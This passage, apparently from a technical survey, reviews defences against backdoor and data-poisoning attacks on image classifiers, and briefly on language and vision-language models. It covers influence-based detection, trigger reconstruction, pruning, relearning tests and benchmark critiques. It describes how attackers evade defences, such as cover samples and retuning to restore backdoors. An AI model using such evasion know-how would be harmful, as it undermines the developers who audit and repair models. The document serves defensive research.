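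Li and colleagues tested Δ-Influence on two backdoors, one triggered by a patch and the other by a faint pattern spread over the whole image, and on Witches' Brew, the targeted clean-label attack. They compared it with five other detectors. Two look for unusual groups in the network's internal activity, and one looks for unusual frequency patterns in the images. The other two, EK-FAC and TRAK, are influence estimators, and Δ-Influence uses EK-FAC to calculate its own scores.

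After the models were retrained without the samples Δ-Influence had flagged, attack success fell below 5 per cent in all six combinations of attack and data set (CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100). With the best competing detectors, it fell that low in three. The table compares Δ-Influence with plain EK-FAC, and the numbers of flagged samples are estimates calculated from the reported rates.

| Attack and data set | Poisoned samples | Found by Δ-Influence | Samples flagged | Share of flagged samples poisoned | Found by EK-FAC | Share of flagged samples poisoned |
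|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint pattern, CIFAR-10 | 500 | 100% | 3,800 | 13.3% | 100% | 2.9% |
| Witches' Brew, CIFAR-10 | 500 | 19.4% | 2,900 | 3.3% | 17.4% | 0.8% |
| Patch, CIFAR-10 | 500 | 99.1% | 2,800 | 17.6% | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Faint pattern, CIFAR-100 | 125 | 100% | 4,300 | 2.9% | 96.8% | 0.9% |
| Witches' Brew, CIFAR-100 | 125 | 62.4% | 3,700 | 2.1% | 47.2% | 0.4% |
| Patch, CIFAR-100 | 350 | 96.9% | 900 | 37.3% | 70.0% | 3.2% |

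Having more affected inputs helps identify poisoned samples. For a patch backdoor on Imagenette, a ten-class collection of larger photographs, 49.0 per cent of flagged samples were poisoned with one input, 66.7 per cent with five, and only slightly more, 67.2 per cent, with ten.

### Missed samples

Δ-Influence missed four fifths of the poisoned images in a Witches' Brew attack on CIFAR-10, but retraining without the images it flagged still stopped the attack. Li and colleagues attribute this to only a few poisoned images causing most of the attack's effect. They support this with a second test, in which they removed only the poisoned images that Δ-Influence had missed, and the attack still succeeded every time.

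One weakness of the comparison is that the flagged set included about 2,800 clean images, while the missed set contained none. Removing those clean images could have helped stop the attack, since their scores also fell when the target's label changed. A fairer test would remove only the 97 or so poisoned images the method found.

Li and colleagues also averaged over only three random seeds. If each run has one target, three runs are too few to rule out frequent failures.

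Missing samples is riskier when the backdoor's trigger is the same in every poisoned image. Li and colleagues found that one such trigger, a faint pattern, survived unless they removed nearly all of its samples, and they recommend it as a harder test than a patch trigger. The fraction of poison identified is therefore a poor predictor on its own of whether retraining will work. The result also depends on the kind of poison and on whether the developer found a random selection or the most influential samples.

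### Clean samples wrongly flagged

In every row of the table, most flagged samples are clean. The harm this does depends on which unlearning method the developer uses. When Li and colleagues applied different methods to the flagged samples, retraining and continued training removed the poison and kept accuracy high. SSD and SCRUB also removed it but lost much more accuracy, and Bad Teacher failed to remove it.

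Retraining and continued training leave out the flagged images. On CIFAR-10, removing 2,800 of the 50,000 training images lowers accuracy only slightly, because the network can learn most of the same things from other images. For Witches' Brew, retraining without the flagged set gave 91.0 per cent accuracy, compared with 92.2 per cent when only the missed poison was removed.

SSD and SCRUB actively change the model's response to the flagged samples, so clean images among them do more damage. They also hide the weights SSD is looking for. Suppose a weight matters 800 times as much to the poisoned images as to the data in general. If only 17.6 per cent of the forget set is poisoned and the weight has ordinary importance for the rest, the ratio drops to

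$$0.176\times800+0.824\times1\approx142$$

To catch that weight, the developer has to lower the threshold, which lets SSD shrink more of the weights the model needs.

The choice of method therefore depends on whether the list misses poison or includes clean samples. SSD and Potion suit a short list of trigger samples with few clean ones, such as a careful inspection might produce. Retraining suits a list that contains nearly all the poison, even if many of its samples are clean. If a person can recognise the poison by eye, they could also check the flagged images and remove the clean ones from the list, which is much easier with 2,800 images than with 50,000.

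Continued training worked better here than in Pawelczyk and colleagues' tests, where it hardly affected Witches' Brew even with a complete list. One possible reason is that it was allowed more computation here. Li and colleagues followed Goel and colleagues' procedure, in which continued training can use a quarter of the original number of CIFAR-10 training steps, while Pawelczyk and colleagues allowed a tenth.

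### Weaknesses of influence estimates

Influence functions assume that training has reached a minimum of the loss and that removing a sample changes the model only slightly. Both assumptions often fail for deep networks. Their Hessians are also too large to compute and invert exactly, so methods such as EK-FAC approximate them. Li and colleagues cite several studies that found the resulting influence estimates unreliable.

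When EK-FAC was used to find Witches' Brew poisons in CIFAR-10, 0.8 per cent of the samples it flagged were poisoned. Because 1 per cent of the training data was poisoned, picking samples at random would have done slightly better. TRAK also did no better than chance. Δ-Influence produced a better list of flagged samples than EK-FAC, but in its full ranking it placed poisoned samples below clean ones more often than above them.

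How much poison the method finds also depends on the image it starts from. When Li and colleagues started from a known poisoned training image instead of the affected test image, the method found 8.4 per cent of the Witches' Brew poison on CIFAR-10, and the attack still succeeded every time after retraining. On CIFAR-100, it found 84 per cent when started the same way, and the attack failed after retraining.

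Li and colleagues used validation data to choose detection limits that balanced poison found against false alarms. A developer who doesn't know which samples are poisoned can't do this directly, but could plant a known poison in a copy of the data and tune the limits on that. These limits may not work as well on the real attack if its poison produces a different pattern of scores.

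## Backdoor defences that need no list of poisoned samples

The unlearning methods in the last two sections need something the developer has found, such as some of the poisoned samples, the trigger or a wrong answer. A developer may have none of these and only suspect a backdoor. Each defence for this situation relies on a side effect that backdoors tend to have, and it misses any backdoor without that side effect.

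| Defence | What it looks for | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | Training samples with unusual internal features | All the training data, an upper limit on the number of poisoned samples, and time to retrain |
| Neural Cleanse | A small patch that sends images of every class to one class | The model and a small clean data set |
| Fine-Pruning | Neurons that clean images rarely activate | The model and a small clean data set |
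| ANP | Neurons that are unusually sensitive to small changes in their weights | The model and a small clean data set |
| NAD | No particular sign | The model and a small clean data set |
| I-BAU | A faint pattern that misleads the model on many images | The model and a small clean data set |

### Filtering the training data

Suppose an attacker marks pictures of planes and labels them as birds. The marked planes don't look like birds, so the network can only learn to label them as birds by responding strongly to the mark. The poisoned pictures therefore share a pattern of activity inside the network that pictures of real birds lack. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, used this pattern to find the poisoned pictures.

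Their method trains a network on all the data and takes each image's representation $R(x_i)$, the list of numbers that a late layer produces for it. Within each class, it subtracts the average representation $\bar R$ and finds the direction $v$ in which the results vary most. Each image gets the score

$$\tau_i=\big((R(x_i)-\bar R)\cdot v\big)^2$$

The method removes the highest-scoring images from each class and retrains the model from scratch. It removes 1.5 times as many images per class as the developer's upper limit on the number of poisoned images.

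In one CIFAR-10 test, the "bird" class contained 5,000 real birds and 500 planes marked with the trigger. The method removed 750 images from the class, of which 493 were marked planes and 257 were real birds. Retraining on the remaining images cut trigger success from 89.8 to 1.5 per cent, compared with 1.2 per cent for a clean network. The published algorithm treats every class this way, so it would discard 7,500 images, of which fewer than 7 per cent were poisoned. Accuracy nevertheless stayed at about 92.7 per cent. The same calculation on raw pixels failed, because the trigger stands out only after the network has learned to respond to it.

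Tran and colleagues also proved a condition under which the scores separate the two groups. If $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the class and $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance of each group in every direction, it is enough that

$$\lVert\mu_{\text{clean}}-\mu_{\text{poisoned}}\rVert^2\ \ge\ \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

where each $\mu$ is a group's average representation. With a poisoned share of 10 per cent, the averages must be about 7.7 $\sigma$ apart, and with 1 per cent about 24.5 $\sigma$. The guarantee is therefore harder to meet when poison is rare. It also requires the poisoned images to be a minority of the class.

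Later tests were much less favourable. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested the method in *BackdoorBench*, a shared test suite for backdoor attacks and defences, and found it ineffective on all four of their data sets. In Abad and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, average trigger success after filtering was 41 per cent with 0.5 per cent of the data poisoned, and 95 per cent with 20 per cent poisoned.

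This is probably partly because CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class. If an attacker poisons 1 per cent of the 50,000 images and gives them all the same false label, the target class contains about as many poisoned images as clean ones. At 5 per cent, the poisoned images outnumber the clean ones five to one, so the clean images are the unusual ones in that class. Tran and colleagues tested at most one poisoned image for every ten clean ones.

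Clean images can also be outliers, and a NIPS reviewer of *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) objected that nobody had tested whether these would mislead the algorithm. The method is still in use, for example in *SCRUB-FL* (2026).

Other filters pick out samples by how quickly the network learns them. Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) flags the images with the lowest loss early in training, because networks often learn a trigger faster than they learn ordinary classes. Wu and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 against LC, a clean-label backdoor. All 500 images that ABL flagged were poisoned when the attacker had poisoned 10 per cent of the data, but none were when the attacker had poisoned 5 per cent.

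An attacker can weaken both signs with "cover samples", which carry the trigger but keep their true labels. *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* reports that such samples make poisoned images less distinct inside the network and slower to learn. Its defence, PGRL, combines a filter for strong backdoors with one for weak backdoors, and needs ten trusted images per class. PGRL kept trigger success below 10 per cent and clean accuracy above 90 per cent against three attacks, while every competing defence left trigger success above 60 per cent for at least one of those attacks. PGRL took about 1.15 times as long as ordinary training.

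### Reconstructing the trigger

A developer without the training data can search the model for a trigger. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) assumes that in a backdoored model, changing a few pixels is enough to move an image from any class to the attacker's target class. In a clean model, moving arbitrary images into a given class, such as "truck", should take much larger changes.

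For each class $t$, the method looks for a small patch that makes the model answer $t$. It describes the patch by a pattern $p$ and a mask $m$, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel:

$$\min_{m,p}\ \sum_x L\big(f((1-m)\,x+m\,p),\,t\big)+\lambda\sum_j|m_j|$$

The first term is small when the patch works, and the second is small when the patch covers little of the image. The developer then compares the patches found for each class. If nine classes need patches of 60 to 90 pixels and the tenth needs only 8, the tenth is probably the attacker's target. To repair the model, the developer trains it further on correctly labelled images with the small patch added. The search has to run once for every class, which means 1,000 times for ImageNet-1K, the standard version of ImageNet.

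BAERASE (BAERASER in some papers) also works in two steps. According to the survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024), it first recovers trigger patterns with a model trained to generate them, then uses gradient ascent to make the network forget them. A penalty that adjusts during training limits the loss of accuracy that gradient ascent usually causes. Trigger shifting is still a risk with gradient ascent, but less of one with Neural Cleanse, which trains on correct labels.

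Both methods depend on finding the right kind of pattern. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, point out that existing searches cover only fixed patterns in the image, so they miss triggers such as a change of artistic style. A search may also find only an alternative trigger, and a repair based on it can leave the attacker's own trigger working.

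Abad and colleagues tested three scanners, Neural Cleanse, Unicorn and BAN, on sets of ten poisoned models. The scanners generally detected working backdoors from BadNets, which uses a patch as its trigger, and AdvDoor, which adds one computed pattern to every image. They missed working backdoors from Narcissus, a clean-label attack.

### Removing suspicious neurons

*Fine-Pruning* (2018) describes a defence in which the developer runs clean images through the network, removes neurons that stay mostly inactive, and then trains the remaining network on clean data. Training on clean images alone would leave those neurons unchanged, just as it would the weight for the dark corner pixel in the *BadNets* example, so the defence prunes them first.

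The defence reduced the attack's success rate to zero in most cases where the backdoor had a chosen target label. It was less successful with a traffic-sign detector where the attacker wanted any wrong answer, reducing the success rate from 99 to 29 per cent.

The paper also tested an attacker who expects pruning and makes the backdoor use neurons the model also needs for ordinary images. On traffic signs, pruning combined with further training cut this attacker's success rate from 90 to 37 per cent. Further training alone worked just as well, since the backdoor's neurons were active on clean images. Pruning is still worthwhile because the developer can't know which kind of attacker to expect.

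Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) targets sensitive neurons instead of inactive ones. Its developers observed that neurons involved in a backdoor are more sensitive than others to small, harmful changes in their weights, so ANP deliberately makes such changes and prunes the neurons that react most.

More poison can make these neurons easier to find. Against an attack called SIG, which overlays a faint wave pattern on images, ANP pruned 328 neurons with 5 per cent of the data poisoned and 466 with 10 per cent. In Wu and colleagues' plots of the network's internal features, poisoned images still formed a cluster at 5 per cent but not at 10 per cent.

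ANP performed well on three of Wu and colleagues' data sets but much worse on Tiny-ImageNet. Its results also depend heavily on how much the developer prunes. ANP needs information from the network's batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the signals between other layers, so it can't work unchanged on designs without them, such as standard vision transformers.

### Repairing the model with a small clean data set

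The simplest repair is further training on a few clean images. Wu and colleagues used 5 per cent of the training data and found that this repair often worked better when more of the data was poisoned. With 5 per cent poisoned, the backdoored network already classified 99 per cent of the clean images correctly, so training on them changed it very little. With 10 per cent poisoned, it classified only 92 per cent correctly, and the larger errors led to larger changes. The pattern was similar for Fine-Pruning, Neural Cleanse and NAD, which all include this kind of training.

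Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) starts by training a copy of the backdoored network, called the teacher, on the clean images. The original network then learns the correct labels while its layers learn to respond to the same parts of each image as the teacher's layers. The developer must choose how much weight to give this matching. Wu and colleagues found that too much weight severely reduced accuracy, while with none the defence failed against Blended, an attack that lays a faint second image over the whole photograph. The teacher may also pass on whatever its own training on the clean images failed to remove.

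I-BAU alternates between attack and repair. It looks for one faint pattern $\delta$ that causes as many errors as possible across the clean images, then adjusts the weights to give correct answers despite it:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le r}\ \sum_i L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),y_i\big)$$

The limit $r$ keeps the pattern faint. Unlike Neural Cleanse, I-BAU doesn't have to search every class separately. But it relies on the real trigger acting like such a pattern, so its search may miss a large visible object or a change of style.

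On CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues found that I-BAU and ANP worked well against all but a few attacks at all five poisoning rates they tried, and that changing I-BAU's settings made little difference. However, *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2024) found that models repaired with either method regained their backdoors after brief training on a few poisoned images.

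### How papers test their defences

Most of these methods looked successful when they were introduced. Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025 to see how claims of success come about. All but two came from nine leading conferences on AI and computer security. The reviewers added the other two, including *Fine-Pruning*, because later papers often use them for comparison.

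More than 73 per cent of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, which both contain only small images. The review's introduction describes this as the share tested on either data set, while its conclusion describes it as the share tested on nothing else. The first reading is safer, since most papers used three data sets. Only about 20 per cent of the defences were tested on ImageNet-1K.

The attacks were mostly old and easy to see. BadNets and Blended, both from 2017, were the most common, and few papers tested clean-label attacks. Abad and colleagues date SIG, the newest of the five most popular attacks, to 2021, but *BackdoorBench*'s reference list dates an attack of that name to 2019. Only nine of the 183 papers measured how well the attacks were hidden.

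About 58 per cent of the papers considered an adaptive attacker, meaning one who knows the defence and tries to get around it. The share was about 67 per cent at security conferences and 55 per cent at AI conferences. These figures count any paper that considered such an attacker, so they don't measure how hard the attacker tried.

| What papers reported | AI conferences | Security conferences |
|---|---|---|
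| Trigger success | about 65% | about 80% |
| Clean accuracy | about 48% | about 39% |
| An adaptive attacker | about 55% | about 67% |

More than half of the papers left out clean accuracy. Some of these papers only detect poisoned samples or models, so they report detection rates instead. But leaving out clean accuracy is a serious gap in a paper that claims to repair models. Only about 5 per cent of the papers reported how long the defence takes.

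### Re-testing the defences

Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, with four network designs and five attacks. They poisoned between 0.5 and 20 per cent of the data and also ran each defence on unpoisoned data. The successful runs took more than 170 days of computing time, excluding Neural Cleanse and Unicorn.

The paper gives the number of defences as 16 in some places and 15 in others. The discrepancy may come from its table of selected defences, which lists 16 methods in 15 rows because I-BAU and BAN share one.

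NAD and PDB performed best on the smaller data sets. In PDB, the developer plants a second, harmless backdoor during training to suppress the attacker's. On MNIST, both defences kept clean accuracy at about 92 to 99 per cent and trigger success at about 10 to 18 per cent, averaged for each type of trigger. On CIFAR-100, they still offered the best compromise, but trigger success was 20 to 37 per cent, depending on the poisoning rate.

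The next table gives average percentages when 5 per cent of the data was poisoned. Without poisoning or a defence, clean accuracy averaged about 80 per cent on CIFAR-100 and 69 per cent on ImageNet-1K. With poisoning but no defence, trigger success averaged about 74 per cent on both datasets.

| Defence | Trigger success, CIFAR-100 | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Trigger success, ImageNet-1K | Clean accuracy, ImageNet-1K |
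|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | 20.5 | 61.8 | 50.0 | 0.1 |
| PDB | 22.0 | 62.2 | did not finish | did not finish |
| Trap and Replace | 17.9 | 53.3 | 11.0 | 14.4 |
| I-BAU | 25.9 | 38.6 | 4.4 | 1.7 |
| Spectral Signatures | 79.6 | 55.0 | 97.7 | 15.5 |
| BadExpert | 87.9 | 82.2 | 69.0 | 76.9 |
| Metasift | 47.5 | 12.2 | 0.5 | 71.1 |

On ImageNet-1K, only Metasift, which searches the training data for a poison-free subset, combined low trigger success with usable accuracy. Another defence, NAD, had an accuracy of 0.1 per cent, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes, and a trigger success rate of 50 per cent. These figures suggest that the network in each run gave every image the same answer, which was the attacker's class in half of the runs.

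Metasift's success on ImageNet-1K covers only BadNets, Blended and WaNet, which all use false labels, because AdvDoor and Narcissus did not work there even without a defence. On CIFAR-100, Metasift cut clean accuracy to about 12 per cent, and it is unclear why it did so badly on the smaller data set. No defence in the table did well on both data sets.

Abad and colleagues ran every defence with the default settings from its published code. They consider this the only fair and realistic choice, since a developer facing an unknown attack has no obvious way to choose better settings, but they acknowledge that it probably underestimates several methods. I-BAU may be one of them, since it did well on CIFAR-10 in *BackdoorBench*. The re-tests therefore show what a developer can expect from the published defaults rather than the best each defence could achieve.

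They also proposed a score for how much the trigger's success rate under a defence varies between data sets, where zero means no variation. Trap and Replace, I-BAU and PDB came closest to zero. But models defended with the first two lost most of their accuracy on ImageNet-1K, and PDB did not finish on that data set. An inaccurate model can have a consistently low trigger success rate, so this score is useful only alongside clean accuracy.

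### What a shared benchmark can fix

Some of these problems arise because each research group builds its own test. *BackdoorBench* provides common code for 16 attacks and 27 defences, along with poisoned data sets, backdoored models and a public table of results. Wu and colleagues used it to run 12 attacks against 16 defences with five poisoning rates, four network designs and four data sets. They report results for 11,492 of the 15,360 possible combinations.

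Common code and data let researchers check a published figure or add a new defence without rebuilding all the old ones. Testing at more than one poisoning rate also revealed patterns such as the failure of ABL when the attacker poisoned half as many images.

*BackdoorBench* also reports corrected accuracy, which it calls robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, trigger success and corrected accuracy after repair mostly added up to nearly 100 per cent, so triggered images rarely got a wrong label other than the attacker's target. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, the total was often much lower. Ordinary accuracy fits this pattern better than the number of classes, which is Wu and colleagues' explanation, because GTSRB has 43 classes and its totals were still mostly near 100 per cent. A clean ResNet-18 classified 98 per cent of GTSRB images correctly but only 58 per cent of Tiny-ImageNet images,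 so even a perfect repair would leave many triggered Tiny-ImageNet images with a wrong label.

A benchmark can also standardise a misleading score. To compare defences, Wu and colleagues use a defence effectiveness rating:

$$\text{DER}=\frac{\max(0,\Delta_{\text{ASR}})-\max(0,\Delta_{\text{ACC}})+1}{2}$$

where $\Delta_{\text{ASR}}$ is the fall in trigger success and $\Delta_{\text{ACC}}$ the fall in clean accuracy. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. Suppose that a defence ruins a Tiny-ImageNet network so that it gives every image the same harmless label. Trigger success drops from 100 per cent to zero and clean accuracy from 58 per cent to 0.5, for a rating of 0.71. A defence that lowers trigger success to 60 per cent without any loss of accuracy scores only 0.70. On GTSRB, ruining the network would score about 0.52, because there is more accuracy to lose. The rating is therefore most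 forgiving of damage on the hardest data sets, and testers should report its two components separately.

*BackdoorBench* shares its code, but that doesn't make its tests harder. Its images are at most 64 pixels wide, and none of its data sets is as large as ImageNet-1K. The attacks are fixed and public, so a researcher can adjust a new defence until it beats all of them, whereas a real attacker can adjust the attack to the defence. Wu and colleagues also left out methods that were hard to reproduce or had too many settings, which makes the results more dependable but means they cover only part of the field.

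### Requirements for a defence evaluation

The attacks in a test should differ in how they hide, because more attacks of the same kind add little information. According to Abad and colleagues, WaNet is hard to see in the image but stands out in the network's internal features, while AdapBlend is the reverse. Grond is hard to detect in the image, the features and the weights. A good selection also includes a clean-label attack and a simple patch, since success against difficult attacks doesn't guarantee success against easy ones. For example, the defence Incompatibility Clustering left BadNets, a simple patch attack, with a trigger success rate of 93.8 per cent on CIFAR-100.

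At least one attacker should know how the defence works. An attacker facing a pruning defence could spread the backdoor over neurons that clean images use, and one facing a filter could add cover samples.

As in tests of unlearning, the tester must measure each attack before the defence runs. Without a defence, Narcissus had a trigger success rate below 0.2 per cent on MNIST, and WaNet's rate on CIFAR-100 was only 34 to 48 per cent, depending on the network.

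Evaluations should test poisoning rates from very low to high, because several defences fail at only one end of the range. They should also report the number of poisoned images in the target class. A rate of 1 per cent adds 500 images to the target class, which has 5,000 images in CIFAR-10 but only 500 in CIFAR-100.

NAD's collapse on ImageNet-1K shows that success on small images is not enough to support a claim about larger ones. A tester who can't use a large data set should limit the claim to data like that in the test. Claims should likewise be limited to the network designs tested. On CIFAR-100, Trap and Replace cut trigger success to about 7 per cent in DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, but only to about 51 per cent in a vision transformer.

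Every defence also needs testing on an unpoisoned model, because a developer who suspects a backdoor may be wrong. In Abad and colleagues' CIFAR-100 tests without poison, average clean accuracy was 72 per cent after PDB and 68 per cent after NAD, but only 40 per cent after I-BAU and 13 per cent after Metasift, compared with about 80 per cent without a defence. Doing well on this check isn't sufficient, since on ImageNet-1K, ABL kept accuracy at 69.7 per cent without poison but reduced it to 0.2 per cent at the lowest poisoning rate.

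The tester should report the run time on both poisoned and clean models, since some defences take longer when there is no backdoor to find, and compare it with the time for ordinary training on the same hardware. Three defences, including PDB, did not finish within ten hours in some of Abad and colleagues' tests, and some ImageNet-1K runs failed after using more than 300 gigabytes of memory. A repair that takes longer than retraining may still be worthwhile for a developer who no longer has the training data, but not for one who does.

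Defences also need to be tested over repeated runs. When Abad and colleagues repeated one CIFAR-100 test ten times, clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but trigger success varied widely for more than half.

Finally, the developer must choose the defence's settings without seeing the real trigger. They can use the defaults, but these may suit a different data set.

*CSO-LLM* (2026) describes a backdoor detector for language models and a way to choose its settings. The developer makes several copies of the suspect model and trains some of them on random parts of a clean data set. They plant a backdoor in each of the others, with a known nonsense phrase as its trigger and a randomly chosen target class. They then try a range of settings on all the copies and keep the setting that detects the most planted backdoors while raising false alarms on fewer than 10 per cent of the copies without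 a planted backdoor. Finally, they run the detector with that setting on the original model.

This procedure needs neither the attacker's trigger nor a model known to be clean. However, if the original model has a backdoor, the supposedly clean copies may still contain it, and a correct detection would count as a false alarm. As with any planted poison, the chosen settings may not work against the real attack. The developer can get some idea of this risk by planting several kinds of trigger and testing the settings on a kind not used to choose them.

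## Testing whether a low trigger success rate will last

After repairing a model, developers often train it further on new data or for a new task. If the repair only cut the link between the trigger and the attacker's answer, a few poisoned samples in the new data may restore that link. A tester can check for this risk by comparing activity inside the repaired and backdoored models, or by training a copy of the repaired model on a few poisoned samples and measuring how quickly the backdoor returns.

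### How a backdoor can go quiet

A backdoor needs a trigger detector and a connection from that detector to the attacker's class. In a toy network, let $x$ be 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, $w$ the detector's weight and $v$ the connection's weight. The trigger adds $s=vwx$ to the score for the attacker's class. With $w=2$ and $v=4$, it adds 8. A repair that sets $v$ to zero completely disables the backdoor but leaves the detector unchanged.

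Further training on poisoned images changes each weight in proportion to the other. If $g$ is the slope of the loss with respect to $s$, one step at learning rate $\eta$ changes the score on a triggered image by approximately

$$\Delta s\approx-\eta\,g\,(v^2+w^2)$$

The bracket equals 4 for the repaired network and 0.0002 for a clean network with both weights at 0.01, so the same step moves the repaired network's score 20,000 times as far. Real networks have many detectors and connections, so this ratio is only an illustration, but it shows how two networks that both ignore the trigger can learn it at very different speeds.

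### The backdoor existence coefficient

*Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (Zhu, Liang and Wu, 2024) proposes a measure of how much of a backdoor's internal activity survives a repair. The tester finds the neurons in each layer of the backdoored model whose activity changes most when the trigger appears. The tester then runs triggered images through the backdoored, repaired and clean models and records the activity of the same neurons in each.

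The tester then compares the models layer by layer with centred kernel alignment, a similarity score that is 1 when two models respond to the images in the same pattern. Let $S^{(l)}_{R,B}$ be the similarity between the repaired and backdoored models in layer $l$, and $S^{(l)}_{C,B}$ the similarity between the clean and backdoored models. The backdoor existence coefficient over $N$ layers is

$$\rho=\frac1N\sum_{l=1}^{N}\frac{S^{(l)}_{R,B}-S^{(l)}_{C,B}}{1-S^{(l)}_{C,B}}$$

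The 1 in the denominator is the backdoored model's similarity to itself. A clean model therefore scores 0 and the backdoored model scores 1. The table shows an invented example with three layers.

| Layer | Clean and backdoored | Repaired and backdoored | Scaled value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.65 |

The coefficient is the average of the last column, 0.70, even if the trigger no longer changes any answers.

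Zhu, Liang and Wu calculated the coefficient for six defences against seven attacks on image classifiers. It stayed well above zero even for repaired models with a trigger success rate near zero. As expected from the toy example, it was particularly high for FST, a defence that gives the network a new final layer. It was lower for I-BAU, SAU and FT-SAM, which all train the network to withstand deliberately harmful changes to its inputs or weights.

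In its standard form, centred kernel alignment ignores overall scale, so a repair that cut the activity of every backdoor neuron to a tenth would still score 1. The scaling is also unstable in layers where the clean and backdoored models are already alike. If the example had a fourth layer with similarities of 0.98 for the clean model and 0.96 for the repaired one, that layer's scaled value would be −1, and the average would drop from 0.70 to about 0.28. Zhu, Liang and Wu give the coefficient's range as 0 to 1, but *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) points out that it can be negative. A tester should report the values for each layer as well as the average.

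The coefficient also requires the trigger, the backdoored model and a clean model, so it is mainly useful in research or in a rehearsal with a planted backdoor. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a measure that a developer could estimate without all three. It applies to models fine-tuned from public weights. They compare the weight changes from poisoned and clean fine-tuning to find directions that are prominent only in the poisoned fine-tuning. They then measure how much of the weight change in those directions remains after a repair.

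At least 93 per cent remained with four existing defences, compared with at most 17 per cent with OrthoPurify, the paper's own method. That comparison favours OrthoPurify, which works by deleting these directions. The directions do matter to the backdoor, though, since removing them cut trigger success to about zero. A developer can find them without a fully trained clean model, because two steps of training on clean data, starting from the public weights, gave almost identical directions.

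### The relearning test

In the relearning test, the tester briefly trains a copy of the repaired model on a small data set that includes a few poisoned samples, then measures trigger success again. Min and colleagues, who call this the "Retuning Attack", trained for five epochs on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The 1,000 included one poisoned image for Blended, two for the clean-label attack LC, five for BadNets and ten for SSBA, which computes a different faint trigger for each image.

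The test uses few poisoned images because even a clean network will learn a backdoor from enough of them. Min and colleagues report that ten BadNets images would raise a clean network's trigger success rate considerably. They therefore put a clean network through the same training as a control. If the clean network learns nothing from five images while a repaired network regains the whole backdoor, the repaired network must have started with some advantage.

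As a further control, Min and colleagues repaired a backdoored network using the attacker's true trigger. They added the trigger to a tenth of the repair images, kept the correct labels and trained the network on them for 20 epochs. A victim who lacks the trigger could not do this, but the control shows whether a network that once had the backdoor can resist relearning it.

The table gives trigger success rates in per cent for ResNet-18 networks with 5 per cent of the training data poisoned. The BTI-DBF defence reconstructs the trigger and then trains on the reconstruction with correct labels.

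| Network | Average before relearning | BadNets after | Blended after | SSBA after | LC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.7 | 0.2 | 8.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Repaired with the true trigger | 1.3 | 1.1 | 4.9 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| ANP | 1.5 | 100 | 54.9 | 82.7 | 97.9 |
| I-BAU | 2.9 | 100 | 100 | 94.0 | 99.3 |
| FST | 0.7 | 100 | 99.9 | 85.5 | 90.4 |
| BTI-DBF | 1.5 | 100 | 99.8 | 68.6 | 100 |

Before relearning, trigger success rates do not distinguish a network treated with FST from the clean network. Relearning on 1,000 images, including a single Blended image, was enough to bring FST's rate back to nearly 100 per cent. Across their settings, Min and colleagues report an average recovery of about 82 per cent for ANP and 85 per cent for FST, which they consider two of the best existing defences.

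Defences did not always fail the test. When only 1 per cent of the training data contained the Blended trigger, the trigger's success rate rose from 0.3 to 0.8 per cent in the network repaired with ANP, while it reached 2.8 per cent in the clean network. In a larger network, ResNet-50, repaired with I-BAU, the BadNets trigger's success rate rose only to 17.9 per cent. All these figures are averages over three runs. With one or two poisoned images in the relearning set, the result may depend heavily on which images the tester picks.

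The two checks can rank defences differently. I-BAU had one of the lower existence coefficients, yet its networks regained slightly more of the backdoor than FST's did. This comparison is rough because the experiments used different networks and partly different attacks. Zhu, Liang and Wu found that the coefficient usually correlates strongly with how well altered triggers work. However, they compared only six defences for each attack, so a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant.

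### The path between the two models

Min and colleagues explain the results by how far each repair moves the network from its backdoored state. They mix the weights of the backdoored network, $\theta_B$, and the repaired network, $\theta_R$:

$$\theta(t)=(1-t)\,\theta_B+t\,\theta_R$$

At $t=0$ this is the backdoored network and at $t=1$ the repaired one. They then measure trigger success at points in between.

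For ordinary defences, trigger success recovered to more than 20 per cent within the half of the path nearer the backdoored network. For the repair with the true trigger, trigger success stayed at or below 2 per cent over the same stretch, and the backdoor returned only when more than 80 per cent of the mixture came from the backdoored network. Min and colleagues conclude that ordinary defences stop too early. Once the trigger no longer changes the answers, the loss is low and further training moves the weights little, even though a small change back towards the backdoored network would restore the backdoor.

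This account is plausible, but relearning doesn't have to follow the straight line between the two networks. Also, $t$ is a fraction of the distance between them, and that distance differs from one repair to another, so two repairs with the same curve could be at very different distances from the backdoored network.

### Path-Aware Minimization

If repairs stop too early, a remedy is to keep correcting the backdoor after it has gone quiet. Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), which Min and colleagues propose, does this by calculating each update at a point slightly closer to the backdoored network, where the trigger still has some effect:

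$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\nabla L\!\left(\theta+\rho\,\frac{\theta_B-\theta}{\lVert\theta_B-\theta\rVert}\right)$$

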